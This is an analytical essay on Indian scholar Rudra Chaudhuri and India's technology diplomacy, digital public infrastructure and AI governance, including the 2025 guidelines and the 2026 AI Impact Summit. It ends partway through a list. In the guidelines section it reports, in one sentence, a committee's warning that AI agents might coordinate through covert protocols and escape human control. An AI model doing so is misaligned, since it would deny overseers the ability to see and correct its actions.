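# Rudra Chaudhuri on AI, technology diplomacy and India's role

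## Career, institutions and the Global Technology Summit

Rudra Chaudhuri is an Indian diplomatic historian who writes about how new technology affects relations between states and how India should use, regulate and negotiate over artificial intelligence (AI). From 2018 until early 2026 he directed Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. There he also ran the Global Technology Summit, a conference on technology and geopolitics that the centre hosts with India's Ministry of External Affairs. He is now a vice president at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank also in New Delhi.

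### A historian of India and the United States

Chaudhuri came to technology late. According to the Carnegie Endowment's profile, *Rudra Chaudhuri*, he studied at St. Stephen's College in Delhi and the University of Exeter, earned a doctorate in war studies at King's College London, and was a lecturer there from 2009 to 2022, the last four years on leave. Before that, he taught at Britain's Joint Services Command and Staff College. In 2012 he set up the British foreign office's Diplomatic Academy for South Asia at King's and directed it until 2022. His academic articles from this period are about wars, borders, parliaments and intelligence services.

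His main book is *Forged in Crisis: India and the United States Since 1947*, which Hurst published in Britain in 2013. It follows the relationship through a series of crises under four prime ministers, from Jawaharlal Nehru to Manmohan Singh, and reassesses non-alignment, India's policy of joining neither Cold War bloc. Chaudhuri argues that Indian leaders acted on both "ideas and interests", taking American money and arms when they needed them without giving up their freedom to decide. In a review on an older Carnegie Endowment page, also titled *Rudra Chaudhuri*, Shashank Joshi, then at the Royal United Services Institute in London, quotes the book's conclusion that "India will never be an ally of the US".

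The hardest case for that thesis is 1962, when China was winning a border war against India and Nehru asked Washington for military help. Many strategic historians hold that the request ended non-alignment, since a country that asks for another's arms in wartime has in effect entered an alliance. Chaudhuri disputed this in a 2009 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. In a 2012 article on Nehru's India, he added that politicians in the ruling party as well as the opposition limited how far a prime minister could go. If he is right, American help and Indian independence have been compatible before, under much worse pressure than today's, and the two countries can strike a bargain over technology without an alliance. The same history is less encouraging for anyone who wants India to get what Washington gives its allies.

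### Carnegie India and ORF

Carnegie India opened in 2016 and works on political economy, security, and technology and society. Its technology programme covers data privacy, semiconductors, AI and digital public infrastructure (shared digital systems, such as identity and payments, that public and private services are built on), along with India's technology partnerships with the United States and the European Union.

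Chaudhuri no longer runs the centre. On February 3, 2026, Carnegie India (2026) named Anit Mukherjee, a former Indian army officer and a scholar of civil-military relations at King's, as his successor. Mukherjee was to start in July, and Arun K. Singh, a former Indian ambassador to Washington, took a leadership role in the interim. The announcement did not say when Chaudhuri left. ORF lists him as a vice president working on technology in diplomacy and statecraft, but does not say when he joined. He was still director at a Carnegie India event on December 10 and 11, 2025, which suggests he left early in 2026.

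ORF is the older of the two institutions. The World Economic Forum dates it to the 1990s and says it aims, among other things, to help shape policy and to "give direction to Indian foreign policy". People move between ORF and government. For example, S. Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asian affairs, is on leave from ORF.

### How the summit works

The Global Technology Summit has run since 2016. Carnegie India's *Global Technology Summit* page lists a report by the centre on each summit through 2023 and on the 2025 summit. For 2024 it lists only a companion event, the Innovation Dialogue, which covers the more technical side of policy. Because of that gap, the April 2025 summit counts as the ninth and the December 2026 summit as the tenth.

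Each edition of the summit has public and closed sessions. The public sessions include speeches, panels and one-to-one interviews, which Carnegie India puts online. In the closed sessions, officials, company representatives and researchers talk off the record. The ninth edition ran from April 10 to 12, 2025, with public sessions only on the last two days.

The agenda in Carnegie India's *2025 Global Technology Summit* (2025) lists speakers from government, industry and think tanks. Chaudhuri gave the welcome and then interviewed S. Jaishankar, the external affairs minister. Later he questioned Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the US National Security Council, and chaired a panel on TRUST, the US–India technology initiative that Donald Trump and Narendra Modi had announced two months earlier. The panelists included a joint secretary from India's IT ministry, a vice president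 of Meta and the head of the American semiconductor industry's trade association. Nandan Nilekani, the founding chairman of the authority behind India's digital identity system, gave a keynote on AI. Officials from Malawi, Uganda, Nigeria and the Dominican Republic described their own digital systems. Samir Saran, the president of Chaudhuri's future employer, ORF, spoke on the first panel of the opening day.

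The December 2025 event was instead timed around the AI summit series, in which governments discuss the technology and its risks. Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second in Seoul in May 2024, and France and India co-chaired the third in Paris in February 2025. India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Carnegie India (2025) counts 27 participating countries at the first summit and more than a hundred by 2025.

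Carnegie India and the foreign ministry held the Innovation Dialogue two months before the New Delhi meeting, as one of its official preparatory events. More than 200 people joined the closed sessions, and more than 1,200 attended the public ones in person or online. The first closed day was about why AI projects that work in a trial so rarely spread. After a general discussion, participants split into groups on health, farming and education. Each group asked why someone had built a given tool, who paid for it, and where its makers got their computing power.

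The answers had little to do with the quality of the models. In health, donors pay for a start-up's tool without a promise that the government will adopt it, and the tool then stalls because the health system has no budget for it. Participants wanted governments to commit their share of the money at the start. The farming group heard that advice may have to be specific to an area with a radius of one to ten kilometres and arrive at the right time in the season. In education, participants wanted tools that take over chores such as grading, and AI tests built around local languages and dialects instead of imported tests.

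Two problems emerged from a separate session for infrastructure firms and model developers. Competitive bidding under the government's IndiaAI Mission had pushed the price of an hour on a graphics processor, the chip that runs most AI, down to 65 rupees. That helps start-ups, but on one-year contracts it may drive the providers out of business. The other problem is the cost of processing languages like Hindi or Marathi. A language model cuts text into word fragments from its vocabulary, and it may reserve only 6,000 to 10,000 of 130,000 fragments for these languages. It therefore has to cut a Hindi sentence into more pieces, and each piece costs money to process.

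The best argument for holding closed sessions is that a supplier may well prefer not to complain about a government contract on camera. The sessions were off the record, but Carnegie India, the organiser, has since put its own summary on its website. The summary mostly leaves out who said what, so a reader cannot tell whether a point was a consensus or one participant's grievance.

### The tenth edition, after Chaudhuri

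The summit kept its format after the change of director, and its tenth edition took place in New Delhi from December 2 to 4, 2026, under Mukherjee. IANS's *India to host 10th edition of Global Technology Summit from Dec 2* (2026), which relays an official statement, described a programme of ten closed sessions and more than 25 public ones, with over 350 speakers and participants expected from more than 20 countries. The theme was *Pravaah*, or flow, meaning the movement of technology, data and ideas across borders. The organisers grouped the sessions under AI at scale, strategic technology partnerships, security and geopolitics, and digital governance and society. Carnegie India's announcement, *2026 Global Technology Summit* (2026), emphasises consolidating partnerships while countries rearrange their supply chains to reduce risk.

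Jaishankar again gave the main address. Webindia123's *"Indian diplomacy important" in era of "pervasive tech"* (2026) reports his argument that technology discussions between states used to concern nuclear, space and defence work, which governments kept restricted. He said AI spreads through commerce and daily life, so governments have to plan around a technology they do not tightly control. He expected each country to find its own niche, with few models to copy. He listed India's strengths as scale, diversity and talent, and named the diffusion of AI into everyday use as an important focus, with digital public infrastructure as the means of spreading it.

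He was less optimistic about security. In remarks published in Open Magazine's *AI, innovation and geopolitics* (2026), he said that no single breakthrough today compares with Sputnik or the first atomic test at Alamogordo, and that no country can shape the international order as tightly as a few once did. He cited the Houthis, the armed movement in Yemen, as a group with modest means that already uses AI. He called the result an "unstable equilibrium" and concluded that India should build capability at home and find supply chains and partners it can trust.

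A panel the same day discussed what trust might involve. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, chief global affairs officer at the American AI company Anthropic, said India had to be part of the debate on AI and digital sovereignty. He also defended export controls as a burden democracies may sometimes have to accept to keep their lead in AI. An IBM India executive doubted that a fully sovereign set of technologies was possible or necessary. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, warned that closed systems create dependence and said governments should weigh the cost of switching suppliers. Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* (2026) lists the other panellists as the head of Nxtra, Airtel's data-centre business, and an expert from the Mercator Institute for China Studies. Three of the four companies represented sell the kind of technology or hosting under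 discussion, so it is not very surprising that the panel leaned towards openness to foreign suppliers.

### What co-hosting with a ministry brings, and what it may cost

Carnegie India gains access to ministers and senior officials. In April 2025 both Jaishankar and Piyush Goyal, the commerce minister, took part in public conversations, and the top civil servant at the IT ministry gave a keynote. The co-chairs of two of the AI Impact Summit's working groups joined the closed sessions that December, and Carnegie India hoped some of the ideas would be included in those groups' first drafts. Few research centres get such an opportunity, though it is harder to establish whether any wording reached the drafts.

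Speakers also gain access to officials. Jaishankar met Cuéllar on the day of the panel, and *Jaishankar meets Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar in Delhi; discusses trusted tech partnerships* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that they discussed possible technology collaborations, among other subjects. Cuéllar already knew the hosts, as he was still president of the Carnegie Endowment in February.

Stein Brok, a senior economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, told a reporter on the sidelines of the event that forums like it play a crucial role in bringing technology experts and policymakers together (IANS, *India has done remarkable job in building digital, local capacities*, 2026). The praise is for convening and has no bearing on independence.

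Any loss of independence would be hard to observe, because it would consist mostly of speakers not invited and questions not asked. A centre that wants the foreign minister on its stage every year has a reason not to embarrass him, even if no official ever asks for a favour. When Chaudhuri interviewed the minister in April 2025, he was also his co-host. Carnegie India says that it takes no institutional positions and that views belong to their authors. That protects what scholars publish under their own names, but panels and speakers are chosen collectively, and the ministry is one of the hosts.

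The April 2025 agenda offers mixed evidence on this. In describing a panel on India's draft data-protection rules, whose speakers included an IT ministry official, the organisers wrote that businesses lacked clarity about timing and that "ambiguity looms large" over the conditions for sending data abroad. This was open criticism of government policy at a government-backed event. But companies would make the same criticism, and two of the other speakers came from Meta and Amazon. The description does not mention what the state itself may do with people's data. The agenda is softer on foreign policy, the co-host's own field. The text for a panel on the state of the world describes India as "maintaining diplomatic balance while asserting its autonomy", wording the government could have used itself. A few sentences of programme copy are thin evidence, and the panellists may have been much more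 critical. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect from a host that is free to criticise its partner but would rather not.

Chaudhuri remains part of this arrangement after moving to ORF, since his institution still often holds events with the officials he wants to persuade. ORF organises the Raisina Dialogue, New Delhi's big annual foreign-policy conference, in partnership with the same ministry. IANS's *India advances global tech diplomacy, cooperation through Technology Dialogue 2026* (2026) reports that ORF also worked with the ministry and the government's principal scientific adviser on a three-day technology forum in Bengaluru.

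## Digital public infrastructure as a way to govern technology

Jaishankar told the Global Technology Summit in December 2026 that digital public infrastructure (DPI) would help spread AI. Few people outside the field had heard the term before late 2022, and Chaudhuri was one of the people who explained it to diplomats. *What is the DPI Approach?* (Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri, 2023) treats DPI as a way to regulate technology as much as a way to build it. Keyzom Ngodup Massally heads digital programming at the United Nations Development Programme, and Rahul Matthan is a technology lawyer who advises India's finance ministry on DPI.

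They object to how governments usually buy software. A ministry that wants an identity register, for example, hires a vendor to build the whole thing. The register then works badly with other systems, and the ministry depends on the vendor for every small upgrade. Under the DPI approach, the government has a say in the design and insists on shared, modular components that later projects can reuse. It also sets up laws and institutions to govern them, and leaves private firms to build most of what the public sees.

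The slogan for the design is "protocols, not platforms". A single company controls a platform and sets the terms for everyone else. A protocol is a common set of rules for exchanging messages. Email uses one, so customers of rival providers can write to each other. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) works this way. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a not-for-profit, sets the rules, and Google, WhatsApp and Walmart's PhonePe offer competing apps. UPI handled 21.7 billion payments in January 2026.

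The paper also recommends keeping data "at the edges". Each bank or hospital holds its own records and releases one only when there is a reason to, so neither a thief nor an official can find all the data in one place.

Two further ideas concern regulators. Under "protocol-based supervision", a regulator changes the network's rules directly, for example by lowering a payment limit, instead of issuing a regulation and waiting for firms to obey. With "obligations in code", the software blocks any transaction that would breach a legal duty, so firms comply by taking part. The authors tentatively call this a "techno-legal" approach, which has obvious appeal for a country with few inspectors.

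### A bank record, step by step

India's Account Aggregator framework, through which people share their financial records, shows how this works. Suppose a woman applies for a loan and the lender wants to see her bank statements.

1. The system first limits who can ask. Both the lender and her bank must have registered with one of four financial regulators, as Outlook Business' *Why India's Digital Infrastructure Struggles Beyond UPI and Aadhaar* explains. An unlicensed loan app cannot send a request.
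2. The lender requests the statements and the applicant decides whether to share them. Her approval creates a digital record, the consent artifact.
3. The system checks the artifact. According to iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*, written by volunteers at an Indian software think tank, the cryptographic handshake fails without a valid one and no data moves. The code has met the duty not to disclose personal data without consent.
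4. The statements reach the lender, who should use them only for the loan. No code enforces that duty. In November 2024 Matthan wrote in his newsletter, *Ex Machina*, that the framework had coded most data protection principles except this one, use limitation.

The handshake can't prevent the lender from later mining the statements to sell her insurance, because it is already complete by then. Matthan pointed to a possible fix, a different system that would split up the data and run the calculation without exposing it. The third step has a subtler gap, because the software can confirm that she consented but not that she had a real choice, and an applicant who needs the money may feel she had none.

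*Transforming India's DPI* (Prabhu and Srinivasan, 2026) puts the framework's traffic at tens of millions of consented data flows a month. That is small compared with UPI's traffic, partly because most people rarely need to share their bank records.

### How DPI became diplomatic language

India chaired the G20, the group of major economies, in 2023. Chaudhuri (2023) writes in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* that few people thought agreement on digital public infrastructure (DPI) was possible when the digital working group first met in February. In April, officials hoped at best for a loosely worded paragraph. After the June meeting in Pune, a consensus "began to emerge" among nineteen of the twenty delegations; he does not name the twentieth. On August 19, the ministers published an agreed text in Bengaluru. It described DPI as shared digital systems that should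 be secure and interoperable and give equitable access to services "at societal scale", within the law and with respect for human rights.

India secured the agreement by accepting a less precise text. The ministers called DPI an "evolving concept" and allowed its components to be proprietary as well as open-source, although proprietary systems are a common cause of the vendor dependence that the May essay warned about. Chaudhuri acknowledges that enthusiasts would have preferred open source and explains that many governments had private-sector interests to consider. He also concedes that nobody can enforce a G20 text, but argues that DPI needed recognition and a shared vocabulary more than enforcement. This seems right about vocabulary but less convincing about safeguards, because the same ministers warned that poorly developed DPI could lead to "improper and unlimited access to personal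 data".

Meanwhile, Indian negotiators were putting similar language into bilateral statements. The European Union agreed in May to work on making its systems interoperable with India's. In June, Modi and President Biden promised joint leadership on DPI, which surprised industry in both countries, and France followed. Chaudhuri thinks the two tracks helped each other because governments had to reconcile what their different negotiators were signing. Digital Watch's *Digital Public Infrastructure* also says the parallel talks played an "instrumental role".

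The May essay proposed an institution to agree on common principles and train officials, and Chaudhuri added details in September. India would host it, help fund it alongside other governments, companies and donors, and always appoint its chair. Countries wanting help would have one place to go. Letting India always appoint the chair looks like a mistake to me, or at least hard to sell to the other funders.

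India's own proposal was the One Future Alliance, a voluntary grouping to coordinate DPI work around the world. Digital ministers "expressed interest", according to UNDP's *G20 Digital Ministers Recognize Digital Public Infrastructure*. ISAS's *The G20 and India's Digital Public Infrastructure* records that the leaders welcomed the DPI framework but only took note of the Alliance. That November Modi launched an online repository of DPI tools and a Social Impact Fund, which Biometric Update's *India launches 25M fund and global repository to spur DPI implementation* puts at $25 million. A government factsheet, Press Information Bureau's *India's Digital Public Infrastructure* (2026), lists India's DPI diplomacy but includes neither the Alliance nor any institution like the one Chaudhuri wanted. The omission does not prove that the Alliance is dead, but the government has stopped advertising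 it.

India has instead worked mostly country by country, and by February 2026 it had agreements with 24 governments. That July, a minister told parliament that Kenya had signed an implementation agreement for DigiLocker, India's digital document wallet, and that work had begun on a basic version for Cuba, according to IANS's *India strengthens global digital cooperation through DPI partnerships with 24 countries* (2026). The minister also reported consultations with seven other countries, including Fiji and Armenia. This is modest progress for 24 agreements. UPI also works in eight countries, although accepting Indian payments abroad is much easier than building a national system.

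### Packaged systems and the Quad

In February 2024, *The Future of Digital Public Infrastructure*, by Chaudhuri and three co-authors (Varma, Matthan and colleagues, 2024), tried to address slow adoption. They estimated that a custom-built system takes one to three years to reach even a pilot and needs engineers whom small countries often lack. More than 75 jurisdictions have under a million people. They proposed selling DPI as a package of ready-made, mostly open-source software that runs in the cloud and comes with draft tenders, training and model policies. Certified firms would compete to install it. Each country would control its own copy and its data, could add features without changing the core, and could switch to a custom system later. They thought a pilot could start three to six months after a ministry committed to a use for it.

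Three of the four authors disclose that they helped build India's DPI. Pramod Varma was chief architect of Aadhaar, the biometric identity system. The three know the subject well, but they are recommending their own work.

In January 2025, Matthan wrote in *Taking Stock* that he and his colleagues had congratulated themselves on signed memorandums, when an agreement to consider DPI was hardly a success. Brazil, the next G20 chair, had its own priorities. Ministries fight over who is in charge, and then someone has to connect the new system to the old ones. He did list projects that had gone live, including civil registration in 525 communes in Madagascar and digital identity checks in 400 Zambian health facilities. He does not say how long they took or whether they used the package, so the three-to-six-month estimate remains untested.

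Matthan and Chaudhuri (2024), in *The Quad Should Support Democratic Public Infrastructure. This is Why*, made a geopolitical case for digital public infrastructure (DPI) to the Quad, a grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. They wrote that a small island state can either pay a global vendor's high price or accept a cheap system from a firm that an undemocratic state may subsidise, with little idea of what happens to the data. They presented DPI as a cheaper way to keep control, and estimated that a pilot in a country of under 25 million people should cost no more than $2–3 million. They asked the Quad to agree on governance principles, shortlist interested countries and set up a task force. They also wanted financial commitments by the next leaders' summit, due in India in early 2025.

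The principles in Quad (2024) meet the essay's first request, but they are dated September 19, the day the essay appeared, so they were not a response to it. Matthan's review four months later mentions the principles and funding promises from various developed countries, but no task force. The summit in India did not take place in 2025. In July 2025 the four foreign ministers launched an initiative on critical minerals, which may help electronics supply chains but does not help a country that wants an identity system.

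### Exclusion, surveillance and private firms

Massally and colleagues themselves say that DPI has the potential to "exclude and surveil people". Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, cites the criticism that Aadhaar has put food subsidies and other essential services out of reach of people without an Aadhaar ID, but does not say how many people this affects. The government says that paying welfare directly into bank accounts saved more than 4.3 trillion rupees between 2015 and March 2024, partly by removing duplicate and fake beneficiaries. However, wrongly removing an eligible person also saves money, so the total cannot be used to work out how many of the people removed were fake.

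The proposed answer is inclusive design, meaning systems that are affordable, easy to use and available in several languages. This may prevent some exclusion, but it gives no remedy to someone the system has turned away. The Quad's principles do include grievance redress, according to LatestLY's *Quad nations focus on digital public infrastructure, affirm principles of inclusivity, interoperability*.

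On surveillance, the most troubling example is Digi Yatra, which lets air passengers check in by facial recognition. The government said that passengers' data stayed on their phones and was shared only with the airports. But *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* (Rajkotwala and Jadhav, 2026) cites technical reporting from 2024 alleging that the original app also sent data to Amazon servers associated with the vendor. If so, the data did not stay at the edges of the system. No law required an independent check before launch. India's 2023 data protection act requires impact assessments and audits only from operators that the government has separately designated, and no Indian statute defines DPI.

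Varma and colleagues would reply that outsiders can inspect open-source code and that countries should hire independent auditors. Both would help, but inspecting published code does not show whether a server is running it, and the advice to hire auditors is not binding.

Mishra also objects that Google and Walmart lead the payments market on a supposedly public system. Chaudhuri and his co-authors see private apps on public rails as the purpose of the design, because no company owns the rails and newcomers can still join. I think this is a good answer to the worry about lock-in but a weaker one to the worry about concentration, since an open network can still end up with two dominant apps.

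NPCI is harder to defend. It sets UPI's rules while running its own payment app, BHIM, on the same network. In 2016, a committee commissioned by the finance ministry found that ten large banks held about three-quarters of NPCI's equity, and recommended separating its regulatory role from the infrastructure. Rajkotwala and Jadhav write that nobody acted on the recommendation, and that India's freedom-of-information law does not cover NPCI. Massally and colleagues had wanted "truly independent technical standards organizations" to design the specifications, and UPI, India's most successful DPI, does not seem to meet that test. The problem gets worse if protocol-based supervision works as promised, because whoever can change the protocol then has a regulator's power without the public debate that normally comes with making a law.

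Patchy evidence makes it hard to weigh any of this against the benefits. *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) and Artificial Intelligence (AI) in India*, a Princeton University research project, says the many claims made for DPI, alone or combined with AI, have not been "rigorously examined or tested".

### Extending the method to AI

Indian officials now want to use the techno-legal approach for AI. An IT ministry subcommittee adopted it in a December 2024 report, according to Chambers, and the principal scientific adviser's office held a roundtable on it with iSPIRT before the New Delhi AI summit. Independent Directors Databank (2026) summarises a paper that proposes using Aadhaar, DigiLocker, UPI and DEPA (India's consent-based data-sharing design) to check compliance on a large scale. Larger or riskier AI systems would face stricter controls.

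iSPIRT makes the best case for this. India has 1.4 billion people and nowhere near enough judges and auditors to police AI by hand, and people who cannot afford lawyers will be harmed first. Rules in the architecture would protect them without a lawsuit.

Some duties can be translated into rules that a machine can check. In iSPIRT's design for training, data enters an isolated "clean room" and the model learns from it under differential privacy. This mathematically guarantees that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^ε, where ε is fixed in advance. At ε = 0.1, the limit is about 10.5 percent. Each use of the data uses up part of a total privacy budget, and the software can stop when the budget runs out. A regulator could set ε and a machine could check it, much as it checks a consent artifact.

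A smaller ε requires more random noise, which usually makes the model perform worse. The paper in the Databank's summary acknowledges this trade-off between privacy and performance, and another between fairness and data minimisation. Testing whether a dataset neglects a group requires recording who belongs to that group.

Duties about what a model says are much harder to code. Software can check whether a request for a bank record has a valid consent artifact, but there is no equivalent check for whether an answer is defamatory or a piece of medical advice is negligent. The same question can also produce different answers on different days. Matthan writes in *AI Liability* that AI is probabilistic, while the law applies in a binary way. According to iSPIRT, he also doubted in January 2025 that technical tools could establish who is liable for AI harms. His doubt is significant because he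 co-wrote the original DPI essay.

iSPIRT's answer is a tamper-evident log showing who used which model and when, without storing the content. A court could use it to find the responsible firm, but would still have to decide whether the harm was unlawful. iSPIRT also concedes that current technology may be unable to enforce use limitation or data minimisation in AI beforehand, and suggests detecting violations afterwards. I think this gives up much of the original promise. Catching violations afterwards is ordinary enforcement with better records, and it needs some of the auditors and judges that India is short of.

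Payments are also easier to govern because a firm cannot use the network without following its rules. An AI developer, however, can train a model outside the clean room, and anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computer. India could still require techno-legal compliance from companies that want government contracts or access to public data. That would cover a farming assistant built on state land records, but not a model that a fraudster runs at home.

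## AI safety, regulation and the international summits

Techno-legal rules cannot cover every AI model, so a government worried about the models themselves also needs people who can examine them. Britain announced the first state-backed AI safety institute after the Bletchley summit. At Seoul six months later, the European Union and ten countries agreed to connect such institutes in an international network. India had none, and *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (Chaudhuri, 2024), a short essay that Chaudhuri calls "a set of loose thoughts", considered what an Indian one might look like.

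### The 2024 essay

Chaudhuri found two camps in India on whether to set up an institute. Supporters thought that an institute on India's own terms would help global cooperation and give the government testing skills it lacked. They also hoped other developing countries would follow, so that rich states would not write the norms alone. Sceptics in industry and government feared another regulator in a field where several ministries already had their own views. Some asked whether India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

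Chaudhuri expects the network of AI safety institutes to influence how the world approaches AI safety, which gives India a reason to take part, but he sees no reason for India to copy another country's model. Britain put its institute inside a government department, the American one concentrated on standards, and Singapore placed its own in a research university. He argues that India has already gone its own way once, with the techno-legal approach.

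He would base his alternative, which "does not even need to be called an institute", at a leading technology university or in an incubator for social projects, and leave rule-making to the ministries. It would offer laboratories to people working on farming, water or health, so that technologists from Kenya and Nauru could work in India beside Germans and Americans. They would get cheap computing power and open-source language models that they could adapt using data from India and similar countries. He says the Indian government has built similar spaces in health and biotechnology.

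There is a good case for this design. Companies speak more freely to a laboratory than to a regulator, and a country like Nauru will never build a laboratory of its own. People who have adapted a model are also better able to judge other people's safety standards.

However, the sceptics' fear rested partly on a mistake. Chaudhuri reports that they saw foreign institutes as "essentially rule-making bodies", and he does not correct them. Britain's institute tests models and has no power to regulate, so it did not have the problem that his design is meant to avoid.

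His proposal also leaves out most of what the British institute was for. Testing comes up once in the essay, among the supporters' arguments, and his own proposal assigns no one to find out whether a model could help a user make a biological weapon or break into a power grid. He writes that the hub should meet the safety needs in the Bletchley Declaration, but a laboratory for crop advice would not do that by itself.

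### The institute India set up

By December 2024, the Indian government was consulting industry, academics and civil society on the scope of an AI safety institute, according to an answer in the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on January 30, 2025. Press Information Bureau's *With robust and high end Common computing facility in place* (2025) describes a "hub and spoke" model in which universities and companies take on projects for a small centre. In May 2025, IndiaAI, the government's AI programme, invited partners to set up "cells" to carry out the work.

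The institute is close to what Chaudhuri wanted. It works through universities, does not make rules, and has a mandate that includes approaches to safety "relevant to the developing world". The resemblance does not prove he influenced it, since the government consulted many people and hub-and-spoke is a common way to organise research in India. The international part of his idea is mostly missing. The call for partners was aimed at Indian universities, research bodies and companies, and the subsidised computing that Vaishnaw announced the same day was for Indian users.

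The first eight projects covered bias, privacy, synthetic data, explaining a model's decisions, making a model forget data it has learned, ethical certification, algorithm audits and a framework for testing governance. A second call added deepfake detection and stress-testing tools, among other themes. These subjects are useful to a country about to use AI in welfare and health care. None of the eight projects is about hacking or weapons, although the mandate includes preparing India for "next-generation AI systems".

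### The governance guidelines

The government published its broader policy, *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025. Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras chaired the drafting committee. Its members included Rahul Matthan, Chaudhuri's co-author on digital public infrastructure, and Sharad Sharma of iSPIRT, so the committee's recommendation of the techno-legal approach is unsurprising.

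The committee wanted India to govern uses of AI through existing regulators and not to regulate the underlying technology. The central bank, for example, would handle AI in finance. The committee decided that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", and it proposed amending particular laws where they fall short. It wanted the law against sex selection reviewed, for instance, because AI that reads medical scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which means preferring responsible innovation to caution when all else is equal. The committee told regulators to avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they were necessary.

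The guidelines give more weight to extreme risks than Chaudhuri's essay does. The committee listed loss of control over AI systems and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among six categories of risk, and warned that AI agents might coordinate through covert protocols. It recommended human review of critical decisions. It suggested automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for human review, as in algorithmic trading. It also proposed a national database of AI incidents, where companies could report without fear of penalties.

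The committee wanted the safety institute to "test and evaluate AI systems for risks", a task Chaudhuri had not given his hub. But the committee did not propose requiring developers to submit models for testing, and it left enforcement to the sector regulators, so the institute can only test the models it can obtain and give advice.

In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) said that the guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". This is a generous reading, because the Bureau also calls them "principle-based and not prescriptive" in the same release. If someone deploys a dangerous system, a regulator can stop it only if another law covers the case.

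The government has been willing to make binding rules about harm it can already see. Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a summary from the week of the New Delhi summit, lists new rules for deepfakes and other AI-generated content, including shorter takedown deadlines. This fits the committee's advice to put "real and present harm" first, but is less reassuring about a danger that might do most of its damage the first time it appears.

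### Adoption first

Chaudhuri defended this order of priorities in December 2025, at the Innovation Dialogue in New Delhi. The Tribune's *India's approach to AI rooted in public benefit rather than fear-driven regulation* (2025), a story from the news agency ANI, reported his remarks. The phrase "fear-driven" is the reporter's, and Chaudhuri's quoted remarks are milder. He called regulation "obviously important" and expected India to adopt some, but he did not think the government wanted to regulate "as the innovation curve is developing". He said Americans and Chinese often discuss superintelligence, while India cares about what AI can do today for farmers, patients and students.

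His example was a service that advises 16 million farmers on their crops in 19 or 20 languages. ANI does not name the service or give a source for the figure, so the example is weak evidence. A farmer who "receives guidance" may use a chatbot every week or have received one text message, and neither would show that the harvest improved.

A year later, at the Global Technology Summit, he compared AI models to engines. The United States and China want to build the best one, he said in webindia123's *India poised to become global model for large-scale AI adoption* (2026). But he asked, "What is the point of the engine if you don't have the roads?" In his view, India has the roads, meaning the infrastructure and ecosystem to bring AI to people at scale. He added that "at some level, models will be commoditised, whether it's Chinese, French, or American".

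Much of the argument depends on the last claim. If several countries sell models that are about equally good, prices fall and no supplier has much power over India. The scarce skill then becomes making a model work for a farmer who speaks Marathi and has a cheap phone. There is some evidence for this. Policy Circle's *India could lead a third way in AI governance* puts Chinese open-source models at 30 percent of global use, and a country that can download a good model is less vulnerable if a company refuses to sell it one.

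At the same conference, Jaishankar called for capability at home and trusted partners. His view was less relaxed, since trust in a partner matters less if India can easily replace it. The two views may apply to different uses. Last year's model can probably give decent crop advice, but a bank attacked by someone using this year's model cannot wait for that model's price to fall. Chaudhuri seems to accept this in practice, since his proposed Trusted AI Corridor is meant to secure access to the top American models.

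Commoditisation is also a poor reason to delay safety work. If capable models become cheap and widely available, so do their dangerous abilities, and a company's promise to supervise its users offers little protection once anyone can download a similar model. A country that buys its models abroad still has to check the safety of the AI applications used within its borders.

### The Global South argument

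Much of Chaudhuri's argument is about who writes the rules for AI. In the 2024 essay he draws on the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an alliance of 29 countries that India began to chair in November 2022. In December 2023 its ministers called for "equitable access to resources" and for help with skills and infrastructure. People in those negotiations told him that access to computing power mattered at least as much as safety, which they saw as the main concern of Britain and the United States.

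He links this to the network of safety institutes, whose members might set global standards, or at least norms that other governments would have to consider when writing their own laws. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) show in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays by Carnegie India staff, that the Seoul declaration was endorsed by a narrow group of rich countries such as Japan, Canada and Singapore, while India, China, Brazil and South Africa were absent. Norms written by that group could easily overlook problems such as a health chatbot that works in English but fails in Swahili.

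The guidelines committee strengthened the argument by pointing out that safety tests themselves need computing power and representative local data. A health ministry that has neither must take the seller's word that a chatbot works. Access to these resources is therefore part of safety, and a summit that ignores it leaves most of the world unable to check whether AI systems are safe.

This supports testing for reliability in local conditions, but frontier risks also concern poorer countries. Software that finds flaws in hospital networks works in any country, and the places with the fewest security engineers may suffer most.

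It is also unclear whom India speaks for. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026), which objects that "Global South" makes very different countries sound alike. Rwanda, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates compete with India for investment and influence, and India sells its software platforms to other developing countries. The paper argues that governments are in effect offering their populations to AI companies as a path to growth. Chaudhuri concedes that national priorities compete and that North and South are rough categories, but he does not explain what India should do when its interests as a seller differ from those of the countries it wants to represent.

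### What New Delhi produced

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The summit adopted most of Chaudhuri's agenda, although many Indian officials had wanted the same things and there is no evidence that they took it from him. Singh and colleagues report delegations from more than 100 countries and about 600,000 visitors, while Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) puts attendance at 300,000. ORF and Carnegie India held a side event where Indian AI leaders met funders and representatives from Africa and Asia.

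The main results were these:

- **The Delhi Declaration**, a voluntary text on spreading the benefits of AI. Singh and colleagues count 92 countries among its backers, including China, Russia, Britain and the United States.
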